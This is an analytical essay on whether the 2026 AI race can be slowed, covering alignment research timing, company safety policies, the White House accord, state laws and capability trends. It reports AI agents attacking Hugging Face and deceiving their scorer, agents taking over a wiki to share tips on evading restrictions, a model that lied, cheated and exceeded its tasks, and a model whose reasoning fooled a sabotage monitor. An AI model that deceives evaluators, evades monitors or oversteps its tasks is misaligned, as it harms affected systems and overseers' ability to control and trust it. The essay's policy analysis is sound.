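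Anthropic's assessment in September supports parts of both views. Its researchers don't think the incidents involved a new kind of misalignment, and they found that biased reasoning had generally decreased from one production model to the next. But they also call the field "unsettled science" and say that monitoring models and preventing cheating become harder as models advance. One person who investigated the Hugging Face attack wrote that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

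Optimists and pessimists about alignment could agree on every figure so far and still disagree about superintelligence. Optimists see developers find a failure, train against it and measure a lower rate in the next model. Pessimists reply that this works only for failures that people notice and survive. A system that could outwit its testers might pass every test and then do something nobody recovers from.

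The optimists have good evidence about present models. At least some developers' models now blackmail, cheat and violate their principles less often than earlier ones did, often by a lot. The pessimists are right that developers are much worse at finding failures than at fixing known ones. In one case, Anthropic's tests missed the problem, its first explanation was wrong, and it still hasn't found a root cause. If finding failures is the main difficulty, lower failure rates on existing tests are a poor guide to how safe the next generation of models will be.

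### Whether research follows the calendar or the models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider and reject the argument that a delay would achieve little because alignment research advances only when the models do. On this view, results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models can also do some of the research themselves. If both are true, slowing AI development slows alignment research too, and a race reduces safety less than it seems to.

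They reply that faster development gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model, or to use it as an assistant, before something more dangerous arrives.

Suppose that AI passes through three levels of capability and spends six months at each. Researchers learn more from better models, so they make 1 unit of alignment progress a month at the lowest level, 2 at the middle level and 4 at the highest. By the end they have made 6 + 12 + 24, or 42 units. If AI advanced half as fast, spending twelve months at each level, they would make 84, even though their progress depends heavily on the models.

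Going at half speed takes 18 months longer and adds 42 units. An 18-month halt would add only 18 units at the lowest level but 72 at the highest, where waiting is also most dangerous. That alignment research depends on capable models is therefore a reason to delay a slowdown, but only a weak reason to reject one. Amodei's version of pacing, which lets companies keep training models, fits this conclusion better than a long halt at today's level would.

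The reply fails if researchers quickly learn all they can from a model. If six months were enough at each level in the example, more time there would add nothing. Recent experience suggests that researchers are far from that point. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. In September it still hadn't studied the case as closely as the others, partly because the case involved an early version of an older model and Anthropic had since changed how it trains models.

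Some recent improvements also didn't require a stronger model. Kouremetis reduced cheating by about three quarters by changing only the instructions. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which suggests that developers could improve a given generation of models by spending longer on it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another argument for slowing down, in which the usefulness of some alignment research depends directly on controlling the race. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems are less capable than the most capable ones it could handle safely. Some research raises that limit. Much of the rest, such as testing for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, helps a developer see when it is about to pass the limit, but this helps little if the company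 feels unable to stop.

They add that many preparations take time no matter how capable the models are. Better AI might help diplomats draft an agreement, but it can't make two governments trust each other by next month, and democratic lawmaking is slow partly because people need time to object. An extra year would help with these preparations even if alignment researchers learned nothing during it.

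### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems did most of the alignment research, a month with a much better model could produce more progress than a year with the present one. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a person and use it to align stronger systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team doing this work in 2024, and that it reportedly broke a promise to give the work a fifth of its computing power. Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people oversee other AI, or even to replace some human oversight.

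Investigators already rely on AI systems to do much of their reading. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years. The METR and Redwood investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand extremely long records, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits.

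The AI assistants also made mistakes that mattered. METR calls them "often-unreliable", and their search for falsified records missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. Anthropic's earlier, smaller search, which also relied on an AI agent, missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the exercise was simulated and nobody was being harmed. An automated alignment researcher could be misled in the same way by the systems it was studying, particularly if it came from the same model family and shared their faults.

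The agents that attacked Hugging Face are unintended evidence of what AI agents can do as researchers. They divided up the work, ran experiments and shared the results. METR thinks they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, although they never found a general way to fool the system that scored them. A group that organised itself this well could be very useful for alignment research, but it would also be hard to supervise, and these agents were using their skills to deceive the scorer.

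Kapoor and colleagues found that agents did badly at open-ended research, so automation will probably help first with alignment work that people can easily check, such as searching transcripts for a known fault or trying many versions of a training method. It will likely take longer to help with deciding what to look for, which is where Anthropic's own tests fell short. A year's delay would be most useful for that work, since people still do most of it and can't do it much faster.

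The value of an extra year also depends on how much of the available effort goes into safety. A developer that raised safety's share of its AI labour from 5% to 20% would do as much safety work in one year as it previously did in four. It would probably learn less than four times as much, since later work tends to yield less, but it could make this change without a treaty. A race discourages the change, because AI labour used for safety can't be used to build the next model.

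## Whether companies and governments have slowed the race

Companies have promised restraint several times since 2023, and governments began making promises too in the autumn of 2026. What happened after each promise is the closest thing to a direct test of how easy the race is to control. Almost none of the promises made in 2026 limited how fast anyone could build AI systems.

### The 2023 letter and the companies' own rules

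In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, less than six months later. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

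Because the letter asked everyone to stop together, each company could wait for the others. Company safety policies were supposed to avoid that problem. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do, whether or not anybody else stopped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within a year.

Later versions of these policies took more account of rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to do so publicly. Google DeepMind's 2025 version presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy without its earlier unconditional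 promise. It reasoned that the world may end up less safe if a careful lab stops while careless ones continue.

The newsletter essay *The Voluntary Brake* acknowledges that Anthropic's new policy keeps evaluations, public commitments and safety roadmaps. But it argues that a hard stop becomes negotiable when the company controls it and treats pressure from rivals as a reason to reconsider.

A company's restraint can sometimes last even if it depends on a rival's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps pacing because it knows the other will race if it doesn't, but this works only if both have already agreed to pace. OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen its rules when a rival is careless, but a rival's caution doesn't oblige it to tighten them.

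Defenders of Anthropic's change think a company can do more good by publishing the risks of its models, describing what the whole industry would have to do about them, and inviting outside criticism. They also hoped from the start that governments would require practices that companies had already tried. This has partly happened. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies had already been writing.

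Anthropic's hard stop has weakened and now depends mostly on its leaders' judgement. Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company could easily tell whether its leaders had changed their minds.

### From the July statement to September 12

By June 2026 Amodei was asking for rules that companies couldn't revise themselves. He wanted the federal government to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

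The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its signatories want the means to slow their industry down, and their number has grown from 1,171 to 1,386. They include Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

But the signatories asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and they committed neither themselves nor their employers to anything. Sutskever said that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that new models would make misuse or misalignment much more dangerous every couple of weeks.

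Public alarm grew in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stage of model training there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. Amodei published his first pacing essay a few days later, on September 12.

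Within a day, Altman, Musk and Google's AI leadership endorsed a slower pace. The only firm commitment in the essay was Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The right to publish could matter a good deal, because researchers had recently discovered that OpenAI kept quiet about an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to share tips on evading restrictions.

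Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, and he put off selling shares to the public. None of the leaders said how fast their company would now develop AI.

Investors took the statements seriously enough to sell AI stocks, which fell in the following days, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, who used to help review foreign investments for the US Treasury, thinks this reaction gives companies a strong incentive not to follow through, even if they sincerely want to.

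### What a company did alone

David Sacks dared the leading companies to slow down on their own. This was partly a taunt, but it is a fair test of their sincerity, because a company can delay its own models without a waiver or treaty.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

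Cancelling a nearly finished product is costly, and OpenAI's decision to do so is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a frontier developer giving up a release for safety. But the delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November 17, at most about seven weeks after the earliest date its cancelled predecessor could have been released. It also cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, so OpenAI may have used the time well.

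The episode shows that a company will hold back a particular model when its own tests go badly enough. It is much weaker evidence that a company will slow its research, because OpenAI could keep working on the successor throughout. There is also no sign that Sacks's challenge influenced the decision.

### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.) Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign.

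Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
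3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord has no penalties. Its checks come from auditors and from each company's own staff and directors, and it gives companies no right to inspect their rivals. But Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

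It doesn't limit speed either, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still train new systems as fast as its chips allow. The controls could make those systems safer, but in Gan's model, developers who feel safer race harder unless a common rule stops them.

Some of the layers also existed before the accord. OpenAI has had an independent board committee on safety since 2024, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed security concerns raised by their own staff months before the July attack. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that executives had called for faster testing, according to company emails. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger, but nobody who could make the company wait for them.

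According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also called it a start. They could all be sincere and still want different next steps.

For two months the commitments had no dates. Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On December 3 officials from the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

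| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These commitments are more useful than undated promises, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask which companies have hired an auditor. But a company can meet the December deadlines by hiring people and publishing a plan. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new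 flagship models between the signing and the first deadline.

### What governments have agreed with each other

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting both countries to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He thought countries would lose less from a speed limit than people feared, because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little advantage.

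The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to less than Amodei's easiest option. When Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September, they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed both. The channel could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either country to slow its AI development. Within days of the summit, Trump publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

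Trump's position seemed to soften in November, when he and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

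That would still be a modest advance. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and extending this to military decisions in general would cover far more. But it concerns how AI is used in war, so a country could keep a person in charge of every weapon and still race to build superintelligence.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which launched on November 9. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the Paris Call covers two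 of the three leading frontier developers but neither of the governments that could stop them.

### The laws that do bind

American states have done more than anyone else to create binding rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, making it the first state to turn something like the accord's third layer into law.

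None of these laws limits how fast companies can develop AI. They could slow companies indirectly if preparing for an audit takes time or if a company embarrassed by a published incident decides to wait. The fines are unlikely to slow them, since a first violation in New York costs up to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about six and a half minutes at its annualised revenue of $81 billion.

Lawsuits might cost companies more. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the company broke California's computer fraud law. A large award would give every developer a reason to contain its agents better. But a company can improve containment without slowing the rest of its research, and courts will probably take years to decide the case.

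The state laws may not last, either. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws with national standards, according to the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. In July, AGORA listed the plan as not yet enacted. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring as much of developers, they would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

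### Amodei's proposed law and Anthropic's 14 days

Amodei's November essay was the first detailed request by the head of a leading developer for a legal limit on the speed of AI development. He wants to limit the use of new models to build their successors. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants victims to keep their right to sue even when a company has complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, strongly agrees with him on the last two points.

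These details make the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to escape regulation, since a company looking for protection would want a federal law that replaced state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. But they don't make it more likely to pass. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had already "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI.

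Anthropic has begun to apply part of the framework to itself. As an experiment, it waits 14 days before letting a much better model help build its successors. Of the measures described here, this wait limits speed most directly, but it binds only Anthropic, which can end the experiment at any time.

It is hard to judge from Anthropic's past whether it would keep such a rule when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz answers that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice. One reason for caution is that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February, changing an unconditional promise because its rivals hadn't made the same one. Those rivals haven't adopted the 14-day wait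 as a common rule either.

### Whether anything slowed

If companies slowed down after September, capability scores should eventually rise more slowly, and they should release new models less often. There is no sign of either yet.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, held the record at 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a 5-point gain should take a little over four months, but this one took about two.

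Other measures also rose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often its agents finish research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (September) | 174 (November) |
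| Freelance projects done at least as well as a professional's | about 21% (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI research tasks its agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |

The last row matters most for pacing, because the July signatories wanted the power to slow automated research. But most of the seven months it covers came before the September endorsements, so it provides little evidence of their effect.

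Two statements from Google DeepMind give mixed evidence on whether its progress was speeding up, but neither suggests that Google had slowed down. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, and its internal measure of capability had been rising steadily. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, was calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in its recent gains.

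Musk endorsed a slower pace in September, but on November 10 he predicted that his company's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. He may be behaving like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, believing that everyone should slow down together but that he should try to win until they do.

Spending hasn't obviously fallen either. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027.

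Spending is a poor test of pacing, however. Companies order chips and start data centres long before they use them, and a developer could slow its research while buying just as many chips to serve customers. On the slowest and safest path in Gan's model, computing power grows as fast as ever, but almost none of it goes to capability research. A better test would be how each company divides its chips between research, customers and safety, before and after September. An embedded evaluator could find this out and, if the company allowed it, publish the answer.

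The capability scores have a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI were probably well into developing their November models when Amodei published his first essay, so a decision in September to slow down might not affect releases until 2027. Amodei also warned that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. Nobody knows how capable the models would have been without the September statements, or without OpenAI's pause after the hacking. The figures show that the race had not visibly slowed by the end of November, but they don't show that the promises had failed.

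### Quick agreement without a speed limit

People who think the race is controllable can point out how quickly opinion changed. In May 2025 Barnett knew of no AI company that was lobbying for international limits. Sixteen months later the heads of the largest labs were publicly asking for a slower pace, and within weeks their companies had signed an accord with a president who had been resisting new safety rules. Inspections usually have to come before limits, because nobody can enforce a limit without a way to check compliance. On this view, auditors and evaluators are the right place to start, and three months is much too soon to fault them for not having slowed anything.

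That is a reasonable defence of embedded evaluators, whose job under Amodei's plan includes checking commitments on pace. It is less convincing for the accord, because its auditors will check whether a company's safety controls work, and they could do that thoroughly without learning how fast the company's research is going.

The agreements are also discouraging because the more parties joined, the less each had to do. Anthropic, acting alone, accepted a short delay, six companies accepted auditors, and the United States and China agreed on a way to warn each other about accidents. Amodei's main rivals have praised his original request for limits on speed, but it has not led to a rule that binds them.

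The September endorsements were a natural experiment in whether the companies only needed to reassure one another. If they were in a stag hunt and lacked only trust, several leaders announcing on the same day that they wanted to slow down should have helped a great deal. The announcements evidently didn't produce an immediate slowdown. Perhaps the companies didn't believe each other, feared antitrust suits, or thought that Chinese developers would catch up. They may also see too little risk, or too large a prize, to hold back even if everyone else did.

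These explanations call for different remedies. Embedded evaluators would help with distrust, and a narrow antitrust waiver would help with the legal risk. A deal would have to include China's developers, unless they were too far behind to matter. If the companies want to win too much to slow down voluntarily, only a government could slow them, and the American government has so far chosen to let them police themselves.
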